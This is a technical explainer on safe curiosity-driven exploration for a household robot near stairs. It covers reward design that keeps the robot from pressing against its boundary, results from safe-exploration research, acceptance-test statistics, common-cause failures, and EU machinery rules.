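A boundary can cost the robot places it never sees, skills it never practises and time it spends pressing against the limit.

The margin beside the stairs takes up only about a sixth of the example landing. The bigger loss is the whole lower floor. The robot can't get there and back by itself, and a permitted area that grows only over safe floor will never reach it.

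Sensors can recover part of this loss by letting a robot learn about ground it never drives on. In the Mars simulation by Moldovan and Abbeel, the rover could measure the height of ground 99 m away with a typical error of about 10 cm. But from the edge of the example robot's permitted area, 0.675 m from the top step, its camera would see only the outer 4 cm or so of the first tread.

Whether the boundary also keeps the robot from learning to use stairs depends on its body. The example robot's wheels can climb a ledge of only 1.5 cm, so it couldn't learn to climb an 18 cm riser even without the boundary. A legged robot would miss out on a useful skill. Skills also build on one another, so prohibiting one can block others. If a robot with an arm may never touch a door, it can't learn to open one, and therefore can't learn to fetch anything from a closed room.

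### Why the robot lingers at the line

The robot loses time because the novelty reward keeps drawing it toward squares it can't enter. Under the 1/√n reward, the reward for a permitted square falls to 0.1 after 100 visits, while the reward for the first square beyond the boundary is still 1. The safety filter keeps the robot out of that square, so its reward stays at 1 while the rewards for permitted squares keep falling. After 10,000 visits, a permitted square's reward is 0.01, and the forbidden square's reward is 100 times as large, compared with ten times after 100 visits.

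Suppose a simplified robot can move forward, back, left or right. It picks a random action one time in ten and otherwise tries to go forward, so at the line it will try to go forward 92.5% of the time. Moving left or right keeps it at the line, and if it backs away, it nearly always returns on its next move. About 90% of all its actions will therefore be blocked attempts to go forward. In ten hours it will spend about one hour moving, almost all of it within 10 cm of the line.

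The robot gets stuck like this if a blocked attempt never changes its estimate for "forward", which happens when it records the outcome only as the result of braking. One solution is to keep two records. The robot's model of movement should record that braking stopped it, while the part that chooses actions should record that proposing "forward" here leads to standing still.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a controller that had no information about its filter could keep attempting unsafe actions. It also proves that a learner without that information can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof concerns long-run performance, so it doesn't rule out a great deal of wasted time first.

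*FAITH* (2026) tested a learned filter over a limited amount of training. When the researchers stopped training the policy through the filter, the policy did not adapt to being overruled and earned less reward. Safety also got slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn. A filter that uses a fixed map would not have this second problem.

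#### Removing the reward for forbidden places

The simplest remedy is to give no novelty reward for squares outside the permitted area. The reward for reaching one drops from 1 to 0, so the robot has no reason to wait at the boundary. If a person later opens a new room, the software turns on the reward for that floor and the robot explores it.

This is harder when the robot is rewarded for surprise, because that reward depends on what the camera shows rather than on a square of the map. The robot could stop at the boundary and earn rewards by watching the stairs. These rewards would soon shrink as the view became predictable, unless something less predictable, such as a cat, was on the stairs.

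#### Rewarding progress

Another remedy is to reward the robot for getting better at something. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, describe a robot that sets its own goals and groups them into regions. It scores each attempt as 0 for a success and as a negative number for a miss. The interest of a region depends on its latest ζ attempts:

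interest = |sum of scores in the older half − sum of scores in the newer half| / ζ.

In the fishing experiment described below, a miss scores minus the remaining distance divided by the starting distance, with a minimum of −1. Suppose the example robot chooses a goal 2 m away, beyond the line, and the filter always stops it 1 m short. Every attempt scores −0.5. After 20 attempts, the first ten scores and the last ten each add up to −5, so the interest is zero and the robot has no reason to continue. If the robot instead practises docking with its charger, improves from three successes in the first ten attempts to six in the last ten, and scores −1 for each miss, the sums are −7 and −4 and the interest is 0.15.

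The robot wastes those 20 attempts in every region it can't reach before it loses interest there. The method also picks some goals at random from the whole space. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that finding a small reachable area among unreachable ones can take an extremely large number of goals. Giving the learner the boundary at the start is quicker than letting it discover the boundary by failing.

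### What experiments have measured

#### Information gained on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel used a simulated rover to test how much caution limits learning. The rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area for 15,000 steps at each of several safety levels. They measured what it learned by the fall in entropy, or total uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required chance of being able to return | Information gained |
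|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Raising the safety requirement from 0.70 to 0.98 reduced the information the rover gathered by almost four-fifths. At 0.98, it still learned more than twice as much as the unrestricted rover, which got stuck in a crater. At a requirement of 1, safe exploration was impossible. Each figure is from one site, so the ratios could be quite different elsewhere.

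A level of 0.70 allows up to three failed returns in ten. That may be tolerable if a failure means somebody has to lift the robot out of a sunken room, but not if it means a fall down the stairs. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can apply several constraints at once, each at its own level. A designer could therefore set a strict level for stairs and a lenient one for ledges, so that the robot gathers some of the information it would miss under a single strict level.

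#### Curiosity inside a safety limit

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested whether curiosity is still worthwhile when the robot has to stay safe. The algorithm considers only policies predicted to stay within a harm budget even under its most pessimistic model of the world. In the first phase, the robot has no task, and the algorithm chooses the policy that will visit the situations where its model is least certain. In the second, it uses what it has learned to maximise a task reward.

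The first phase exists because the best policy may lie outside the set the robot can initially show to be safe. To enlarge that set, the robot needs data from situations near the limit. A learner that pursues only the task reward has no reason to collect those data if it expects little reward there.

| Compared with | Simulated task | Result for ActSafe |
|---|---|---|
| A learner that pursued only the task reward | Three navigation tasks with rare rewards | Much better on all three, with one violation of the safety limit |
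| Random, reward-only and optimistic explorers | Swinging up a pole on a cart, with a rare reward | Best; only the optimistic explorer also learned anything useful |
| A curious learner with no safety limit, and a version of ActSafe without the pessimism | Swinging up a pendulum and a pole | No harm during learning, but a lower final reward |
| LAMBDA, an earlier safe learner | Navigation by camera | Slightly lower reward, with much less harm |

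Curiosity helped most when rewards were rare, and the safety limit reduced reward somewhat. The camera-based tasks also began with 200,000 steps in which the robot gathered data without a penalty for unsafe behavior. At one action a second, this phase would take the example robot about 56 hours, and someone would have to be ready to catch it.

Later work mostly relies less on undirected curiosity. Wendl and colleagues, whose team overlaps with ActSafe's, object that a separate curiosity phase wastes computation and exploration on a policy unrelated to the task, and that the robot may perform arbitrarily badly in the meantime. They combine the task reward and a bonus for uncertainty in a single objective. Vignola and colleagues compared their method with two versions of ActSafe that explored without a task for the first three or five episodes. On the pendulum task, their method found the best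 policy sooner because it takes detours only when it needs the data. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) goes further, with an algorithm that reduces uncertainty only in the regions it needs for the best performance.

These criticisms are fair if the designer knows the task. All three papers evaluate exploration by a known reward, so learning about anything else counts as waste. A robot meant to discover things nobody specified has no such reward, and a phase of undirected curiosity may be the most valuable part of its training.

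### Why no learner can safely try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a learner cannot both explore enough to succeed in every possible world and keep itself safe in a dangerous one.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from where it is. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a robot wrecked at the bottom of the stairs meets it by doing as well as a wrecked robot can. Even so, they prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

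The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, which they call "No Heaven": no course of action leads to near-maximum reward forever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose any course of action, such as driving forward for ten steps at the top of the stairs. Suppose that the agent keeps returning to the top of the stairs but tries this only five times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second world, identical to the real one except that the sixth attempt brings maximum reward forever.
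3. A computer program could describe this second world, so the agent has to do well there too. Nothing it has seen so far distinguishes the two worlds.
4. An agent that never makes the sixth attempt misses the endless reward in the second world, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to the seventh attempt and every later one. The agent must therefore try every course of action again and again without end.
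5. If one of these has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With ε at 1%, the chance is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The agent can survive only if it becomes unable to destroy itself, so that no recognizable situation keeps giving it a fixed chance, however small, of doing so. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself.

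One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out because he thought it unlikely and didn't try, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that a robot with a boundary will fall. If the boundary works perfectly, the robot can't reach the stairs, so it belongs to the "incapacitated" case. The term applies here only to falling, and the robot can still explore the permitted area.

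If the boundary is imperfect, a robot that keeps testing it is likely to get through eventually. Suppose the filter fails once in a million attempts. The lingering robot described above makes about 3,240 blocked attempts an hour, so it would fall after about 13 days on average. Removing the reward for forbidden places therefore makes the robot safer and also saves time.

The result also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. A designer who tells the robot that the top step is a drop rules out the world where the sixth attempt brings endless reward. Since the robot only has to work in a house, it can do without the certainty of succeeding in every conceivable environment.

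Cohen and colleagues show with a small example why a sensible agent might stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the change never comes. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and still gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it should stop. It may miss a reward by stopping, but by the theorem, any agent that refuses to accept such losses will eventually be destroyed if destruction remains possible.

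They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

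Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and it is not guaranteed to perform better than the mentor. If the example robot's owner never looks behind the bookcase, the robot may never find out what is there.

### Limits that help a robot learn

Researchers in developmental robotics, who take human development as a guide for robot learning, argue that limits can also help, because a robot in an unlimited world learns badly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the set of skills a robot could learn is infinite, so it can't learn them all in a lifetime. The robot also has to attempt each kind of goal several times to find out whether it is improving. If it needs 20 attempts of 30 seconds each, testing 1,000 goals takes about a week of continuous practice.

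They conclude that a learner needs something to limit what it explores. In animals and children, the body sets some of these limits. An infant who can't yet walk has fewer places to explore. Adults also limit exploration by directing the infant's attention to some activities and away from others.

*Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011), by the same team, describes an experiment with this kind of guidance. A robot arm with six joints learned to drop the hook of a fishing rod at chosen points on the water. Each movement had 24 adjustable numbers, too many for the arm to try every combination. At regular intervals, a teacher demonstrated a movement that reached a point the arm had not yet reached. The arm tried small variations on it and then went back to choosing its own goals. The team reports that this combination gave the arm both a wide range of skills and expertise in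 particular areas. The experiment assumed a teacher with perfect knowledge, which an ordinary owner does not have.

This argument supports the general use of limits, but it doesn't justify every safety boundary. A limit helps when it removes things that the robot can't learn or will never need. Blocking the stairs therefore helps a wheeled robot, but blocking a room full of toys would keep it from things it can learn and may need.

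#### Directing curiosity with a purpose

A designer can also narrow a robot's exploration without drawing any line on the floor. The main proposal of Baldassarre and colleagues is to give a curious robot a purpose, meaning something its designer or user wants from it. Their framework has three levels:

- The purpose is in the person's mind, for example having the toys tidied away.
- The robot holds its own version of the purpose, which they call a desire. A designer can build a desire in, or the robot can learn it from its user.
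- In each particular place, the desire corresponds to specific goals, such as blocks in the box in one room and dolls on the shelf in another.

A purpose can also be to avoid something, which the framework represents with a negative value. The robot can combine its desires by weighing them against one another, or by ranking them so that it fully satisfies its desires for safety before it acts on the others. Only ranking is suitable near a staircase, because under a weighted sum, enough novelty could outweigh the danger of a fall. The robot still needs a separate filter, because the ranking is part of its own motivation and it may have learned or understood the purpose wrongly.

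*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested part of this idea on a simulated robot arm. The arm stood on a table with three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user told it to learn to manipulate blue or green objects. A language model picked out the relevant cube, and the arm started each attempt close to it. The arm received three equally weighted rewards: one for novelty, one for coming within 15 cm of the relevant cube and one for lifting it at least 5 cm.

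The team then tested the arm on 24 goals it had not been told about. It did much better than two purely curious systems on goals that involved the relevant cube. It also learned to pick up that cube and place it in a box, which neither of the others had begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on unrelated goals. Focus therefore limits discovery too, since the arm learned less about the things its user had not mentioned.

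It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the purpose itself. The reward for lifting is a large hint about how to pick up a cube, and the purely curious systems didn't get one. However, the arm also got better at pushing, which the extra rewards did not directly train. Most of the results come from only three training runs per condition, and the team had to reimplement one of the two rival systems because its code was not available.

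A purpose such as "learn about the toys" would focus the example robot on the bedroom floor. It would then have less reason to approach the boundary at the stairs, unless someone had left a toy there.

### Recovering lost discoveries

A person can help the robot recover some of what it loses by staying inside the boundary. Different methods recover different losses, so a designer should decide which loss matters before choosing a method.

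| Method | What it can recover | What it misses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Skills, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Supervised excursions | Places, and whatever is in them | Takes a person's time, and the person may react too late |
| A padded low step | Experience of rolling off a real edge | The appearance and danger of real stairs |
| Demonstrations | Skills that a person already has | Anything the person would not think to show |

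#### Simulation

A simulated robot can fall down stairs repeatedly without damage. In *Curiosity-driven learning of traversability affordance on a mobile robot*, Uğur, Doğar and colleagues used a simulator to teach a wheeled robot which objects block its way. Boxes and upright cylinders do, balls roll aside, and a cylinder on its side may do either, depending on the direction it faces. After 25 initial trials, the robot predicted the result of each move and made the move only if it was unsure. This curiosity reduced the number of collisions it needed to learn. The trained classifier also worked on the real robot.

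In the simulation, the robot learned about the shapes that the team had put there. A simulator is therefore a good way to teach skills that a boundary keeps the robot from learning, but a poor way to replace the unexpected discoveries that are the main reason for giving a robot curiosity.

#### Supervised excursions

Taking the robot to a real place outside its boundary can expose it to surprises it would otherwise miss. Somebody could take the example robot downstairs and let it explore the hall on a tether. But the robot weighs 20 kg, so carrying it down a staircase is dangerous, and a household that wants to do this often might do better with a second robot that stays downstairs.

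The best time for an excursion is when the robot has run out of things to learn upstairs. Nguyen and colleagues agree that this is, in theory, the best moment for a teacher to step in, but note that it is hard to tell when a robot is stuck. One test is whether their measure of interest has fallen close to zero for every kind of goal in the permitted area. If it has, the robot needs somewhere new to explore.

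#### A padded low step

Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a beginner learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, keeping it low enough that it would land safely if switched off. A padded step 3 cm high similarly lets a wheeled robot make mistakes at low risk. Rolling off it releases only about 1% as much energy as falling down the full staircase. The step needs a ramp so the robot can get back up.

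However, a low step looks very different from the top of a staircase. If its lower surface is as deep as an ordinary tread, the example robot's camera can see that surface from up to 4.7 m away, which is farther than the landing is long. On the real stairs, the first tread stays hidden until the camera is 0.78 m from the edge. A miniature flight with 3 cm risers and 4.7 cm treads would have the same slope as the real one, so its first tread would stay hidden until the camera was equally close.

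The robot could also wrongly learn that edges are safe if it rolls off the low step 50 times without harm. The step is useful for testing sensors and learning how the wheels behave at an edge, but the real stairs should stay outside the boundary however well the robot does on the step.

#### Demonstrations

Nguyen and colleagues compare several kinds of teaching. A teacher can give marks, show the robot how to reach a goal it has chosen, show it a new goal, or put it in a new situation and let it learn there alone. They prefer to show the robot both an action and its result, because it can then copy the action or look for its own way to get the same result.

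The choice of demonstration affects how much the robot discovers afterwards. Showing the nearest unreached goal keeps the steps small but opens no new territory, while the furthest one may be too difficult. The final method used a random choice among the unreached goals.

After each demonstration, the robot experiments with small variations. This is harmless when the worst result is a badly aimed fishing hook, but if a person demonstrates stair descent by steering a legged robot down a staircase, a small variation could put a foot past the edge of a tread. The legged robot should therefore try its variations in a simulator first.

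## Testing the boundary and keeping it valid

An exploration boundary depends on estimates of quantities such as the robot's braking distance, its position error and how often its sensors miss an edge. Before the robot explores alone, the designer should check these estimates with an acceptance test of the real robot on the real floor. The result holds only while the robot and the house stay the same, so some changes require a new test.

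### The acceptance test

The tester replaces the learner with a simple program that repeatedly commands the robot to drive at the stairs. The learner's policy changes as it learns, so passing the test with the current policy would prove little about later ones. If the safety filter can stop the worst commands the tester can devise, it should also handle whatever the learner later commands.

1. Check the drawing against the floor. The tester measures the distance from the top step to the boundary at both ends and in the middle, then pushes the robot along the line and compares its reported positions with the tape measure. If the map is rotated by just 1°, the line is about 5 cm out at one end of the 3 m step, which uses up the whole allowance for map error.
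2. Drive slowly at the edge on purpose, with the robot on a tether or at a shallow mock step.
3. Repeat at top speed, then at awkward angles, in reverse and while turning.
4. Disable one safeguard at a time and repeat the drives.
5. Repeat everything in the worst conditions the house can produce.

If its map and position estimate are exact, the example robot should stop with its rim 20 cm from the top step. The tester can anchor the tether at the far wall and set its length so that it goes tight when the rim is 5 cm from the edge. That leaves 15 cm to observe an overshoot. A trial counts as a fall if the tether has to stop the robot. The tester has to move the anchor for approaches near the ends of the step, because a tether set for the middle would go tight too early there. The tether must hold much more than the robot's weight of about 200 N, and nobody should stand on the stairs below.

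A padded mock step is enough to test the cliff sensors, but it looks too different from a real staircase to test the camera, so the tester has to check the camera at the real stairs.

The angle of approach matters because a camera can detect the edge most easily when the robot drives straight at it. Suppose the example robot's camera has an 87° horizontal field of view, like the depth cameras on Caroleo and colleagues' robot. If the robot's path meets the edge of the top step at less than about 46°, the nearest part of the edge is outside the picture. If the robot backs toward the step, none of the edge is in the picture.

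Disabling safeguards one at a time shows whether the others work. When all of them are on, the keep-out zone stops the robot every time, so the drop sensors could fail without anyone noticing. The tester should remove the zone and test the sensors alone, then restore the zone and have the software ignore the sensors. With only the cliff sensors working, the example robot must drive at no more than 0.17 m/s, so this trial should also check that the robot slows down when its camera fails. Cutting the power during an approach shows whether the brakes engage by themselves.

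| Condition | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dark carpet | Lay the blackest rug in the house up to the edge | The robot stops, perhaps too early |
| Sunlight | Test when the sun falls on the top step | The robot stops in the usual place, or slows down because measurements are missing |
| Dirty sensor | Put dust or a greasy smear on each sensor window | The robot still stops, or reports the fault and stays still |
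| Wrong starting position | Tell the robot it is 0.5 m further from the stairs than it is | The drop sensors stop it, or it notices the mismatch and stays still |
| Wrong floor | Load the downstairs map and put the robot upstairs | The robot waits for a person to confirm the floor |

The wrong starting position is the hardest of these conditions for the map. With an error of 0.5 m, the keep-out zone would let the robot's centre go 5 cm past the top step, so only the drop sensors could prevent a fall.

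### How many trials are enough

A run of trials without a fall puts an upper limit on the fall rate. If the robot has a chance p of falling on each approach, its chance of completing n trials without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Thirty clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the robot falls on fewer than about one approach in ten.

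Suppose the example robot approaches the stairs 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and the designer will accept fewer than 0.1 falls a year. The chance of a fall on each approach must then be below 0.1/7,300, or 1 in 73,000. Showing this takes 3 × 73,000 = 219,000 trials without a fall. At one a minute, day and night, they would take five months.

Testing two safeguards separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If the keep-out zone and the drop sensors each pass 900 trials without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident for each one that it fails less than once in 300 approaches. These trials take 30 hours in total at one a minute. If the failures are independent and both limits hold, both safeguards fail together less than once in 300 × 300 = 90,000 approaches, or about 0.08 times a year. The designer can be only about 90% confident that both limits hold, but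 about 1,100 trials of each safeguard would raise that to 95%.

A single failure in 900 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 190. The tester can restore the 1 in 300 limit by continuing to about 1,420 trials with no further failure. If the designer fixes the fault instead, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier trials were run on the robot before it was changed.

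The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Three speeds, five angles and four conditions make 60 combinations, so 900 trials split evenly allow only 15 of each. If a safeguard failed one time in ten in a single combination, such as low sun at a shallow angle, it would have a 21% chance of passing all 15 trials. The combinations that look most dangerous should therefore get more trials.

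### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong answer if one cause can defeat both safeguards. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, dust could cover both the cliff sensors and the lidar that the robot uses to find its position on the map.

If a shared fault defeated both the keep-out zone and the drop sensors on one approach in 1,000, the robot would fall about seven times a year, roughly 90 times as often as the calculation predicted. The separate tests could easily miss this fault, since it would have a 41% chance of never appearing in 900 trials. The total would stay below 0.1 falls a year only if the fault occurred less than about once in 390,000 approaches.

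| Shared cause | What it can defeat |
|---|---|
| Wrong position estimate | The keep-out zone and the speed limit near the stairs |
| Dust or pet hair | The camera, the cliff sensors and the lidar |
| Low sunlight | The infrared depth camera and the cliff sensors |
| Slippery floor | Every safeguard that relies on braking |
| Crashed or overloaded computer | Every safeguard that runs on it |

Designers should count safeguards as one if they depend on the same thing. For example, a keep-out zone and a speed limit near the stairs both use the robot's position estimate, so both fail if the robot is 1 m closer to the stairs than it calculates. A closed gate is a better second safeguard because none of the causes in the table affects it.

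A tester can also create the shared cause deliberately and leave both safeguards on. Suppose the sensors are dirty one day in 50, and a robot with dirty sensors completes 900 trials without a fall. Dirt then causes falls on fewer than 1 in 15,000 approaches (50 × 300). That limit still allows about 0.5 falls a year, five times the target, so someone would also have to clean the sensors more often.

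### What household test standards measure

The published test standards for household robots give little help with drops. The most general one, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (IEC 62849:2025). It covers wheeled indoor robots up to 1.75 m tall and 0.7 m wide, with a top speed of up to 1.5 m/s. The example robot's width and speed are well within these limits, but the standard does not cover safety or set a minimum level of performance.

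One of its tests measures the greatest height difference the robot can cross when moving up and down between two floor levels, with a suggested starting height of 17 mm. If the manufacturer states in the instructions that the robot will not climb certain heights, the tester skips them and notes this in the results. The robot succeeds in this test by going over the drop, so it gets no credit for correctly stopping at an edge.

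Another test in IEC 62849 checks how a moving robot handles a single step. It is the standard's closest match to the top of a staircase, but the test bed lacks a staircase's hidden treads and long fall.

The number of trials is also much too small for stairs. To show that a robot can cross a threshold of a given height, the tester needs three successes in a row from each of three starting positions. A robot that passed all nine trials could still fail up to 28% of the time. Most of the tests take place on bare pine boards at about 200 lux, though a separate test varies the lighting. Direct sunlight is hundreds of times brighter. Testers also leave every safety device working, so they don't find out what happens when one fails.

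Some of the procedures are still worth copying. IEC requires at least three robots of the same model, forbids software changes during a set of tests and has the tester report the software version. It also recommends tracking the robot's position to within 1 cm at least 30 times a second. At its top speed, the example robot moves less than 2 cm between readings.

Three related documents cover robot testing, but none requires manufacturers to drive a robot towards a staircase. IEC/ASTM 62885-7 measures how well robot vacuums perform at dry cleaning and doesn't cover falls. IEC 62849 uses the same basic test box, which has walls at least 0.3 m high on every side. ISO/TR 23482-1, the companion report to ISO 13482, does cover safety, but manufacturers choose among its test methods after assessing their own robot's risks.

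### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and contains a rule close to an exploration boundary. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not cause it to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

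A permitted area is one way to define the movement space. The word "task" fits a curious robot less well, because such a robot explores without one, so a manufacturer would probably have to define exploration itself as the task.

Several other requirements affect a robot that learns:

- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
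- The risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, with any special equipment they need.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both.

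The first requirement supports not letting the learner decide which floor is safe. A phone app that lets an owner delete the keep-out zone at the stairs would be hard to reconcile with it. The last requirement doesn't mention drops, and a manufacturer could argue about whether a staircase counts as an obstacle. However, a separate clause requires the machine's movement to take account of the risks in the area where it will work.

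#### Outside assessment of learned safety components

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need assessment by a third party. Two of them involve machine learning. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other is machinery with such a system built in, for which the third party assesses only that system.

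The manufacturer can choose whether an independent body, called a notified body, examines a sample of the design, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system or checks each machine individually.

The requirement depends on which part of the robot learns. If the example robot's explorer learns but a fixed program enforces the boundary, neither category seems to apply. If the robot relies on a learned drop detector or recovery policy that keeps changing, it probably needs outside assessment. It is less clear whether a neural network that stops learning before sale still counts as self-evolving. *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, from IBF Solutions, which sells machinery-safety software, reports industry groups' complaints that the meaning of these categories is unsettled. This uncertainty is another reason to use a fixed safety filter.

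#### Whether the law covers a home robot

The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi probably qualifies. A general-purpose learning robot may not count as a household appliance, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies. The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, which covers many of today's robots that learn by trial and error.

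#### Changes made in 2026

The start date of 20 January 2027 appears to be firm. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the amendments up to 27 July 2026, and none of them delays it. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an autumn 2026 webinar notice from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives the same date.

Four trade associations had asked for at least 24 more months before the rules on learned safety components applied. The European Trade Union Confederation objected, arguing that outside assessment is crucial for these machines. IBF Solutions reports that an updated position paper from March 2026 dropped the request without giving a reason. The industry groups still wanted to postpone some cybersecurity rules until December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026)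 shows that these include the rule on logging safety software. None of the amendments on IBF's list grants this postponement.

The main change came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

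Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs safety functions in machines, and that its failure could kill or seriously injure workers. But the Omnibus keeps the outside assessment of learned safety components. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products also start on 2 August 2028, so the effect on safety depends mainly on what the Commission writes.

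### What should trigger a new check

Any change that affects how the robot senses, locates itself, moves or stops can invalidate the acceptance test result. A short check of 30 approaches without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 10%, so it can reveal a major fault but can't replace the full test.

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Reaction time, drop detection, the filter's rules | The full test if the update affects sensing, position, the filter or the motors; otherwise 30 approaches |
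| New gait, wheels or load | Stopping distance, camera height | The hazard analysis, the margin calculation and the full test |
| Moved furniture | The position estimate, the view of the edge | The check against the tape measure, then 30 approaches |
| New floor or rug | Braking, the cliff sensors' readings | Stopping distance, the cliff sensor trials and 30 approaches |
| Fall or near miss | Unknown until someone finds the cause | The full test, after the repair |

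Ordinary learning is not on the list because the acceptance test doesn't depend on the learner's policy. A legged robot that learns a new gait is an exception, because the gait can change its stopping distance.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. Owners who modify their own robot for their own non-professional use are exempt. Few of the changes in the table would count as substantial, but the robot still needs a new check after each of them.

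Safeguards can also break without any visible change. Suppose a cliff sensor fails silently once a year on average. If someone checks it every week, each failure lasts half a week on average, so the sensor is broken about 1% of the time. That is three times the limit of 1 in 300. A daily check reduces it to about 1 in 730. A hollow in the charging dock beneath the sensors could automate the check. Each sensor should then detect a drop whenever the robot docks, and the robot should stay there if any sensor doesn't.

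### What to log

The robot should record four things while it explores:

- every filter intervention, with the time, the place, the proposed action and the action the robot carried out
- the closest approach of its centre to the edge in each session
- every position jump, meaning a change in its estimated position that is larger than it could have driven
- the version of its safety software.

The example robot gets ten position updates a second and can drive at most 5 cm between them. A 20 cm jump in position between updates is therefore an error, and the robot should stop because the jump exceeds the margin's 15 cm allowance for position error.

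A change in how close the robot comes to the top step can warn of a problem before any fall. The robot's centre should stay at least 0.45 m from the step. If the closest approach shrinks from 0.47 m to 0.41 m over a month, the brakes may be wearing or the floor may have become slippery. The robot calculates this distance from its own position estimate, so someone should check the distance with a tape measure from time to time to catch errors in that estimate.

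The European Union also requires machines to be able to keep a record of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each software upload. A self-evolving machine that relies on software for safety must also keep data on its safety decisions for one year. Authorities can request both records to check that the machine complies.

#### Reading the intervention rate

The filter intervenes only when the learner proposes a forbidden move. If interventions per hour rise while the boundary, the filter and the house stay the same, the learner is proposing more forbidden moves, perhaps in search of novelty. If the learner receives a penalty for each intervention, the rate should normally fall.

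If the filter intervened 20 times last week and 25 times this week over the same number of hours, the increase may just be chance. A rise from 20 to 40 is harder to explain by chance, though interventions often come in bursts, which makes the weekly count vary more. The rest of the log helps identify the cause.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More interventions along the line, mostly for driving outward | The learner is pressing on the boundary | Remove any reward for forbidden floor, or open a new room |
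| More interventions and more position jumps | The position estimate has got worse | Stop exploring and check the map |
| More interventions at one spot far from any edge | A false alarm, such as a dark rug | Inspect the floor, and leave the sensors uncovered |
| No interventions at all | A learner that avoids the line, or a filter that has stopped working | Drive at the line on purpose, on a tether |

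A rising rate also undermines the test statistics, which were based on 20 approaches a day. If the safeguards fail once in 73,000 approaches, 20 a day means an average of one fall in ten years, and 200 a day means one a year. The robot that lingers at the line makes 3,240 blocked attempts an hour. If each attempt carried the same risk, it would fall after less than 23 hours on average, even though it had passed the acceptance test.
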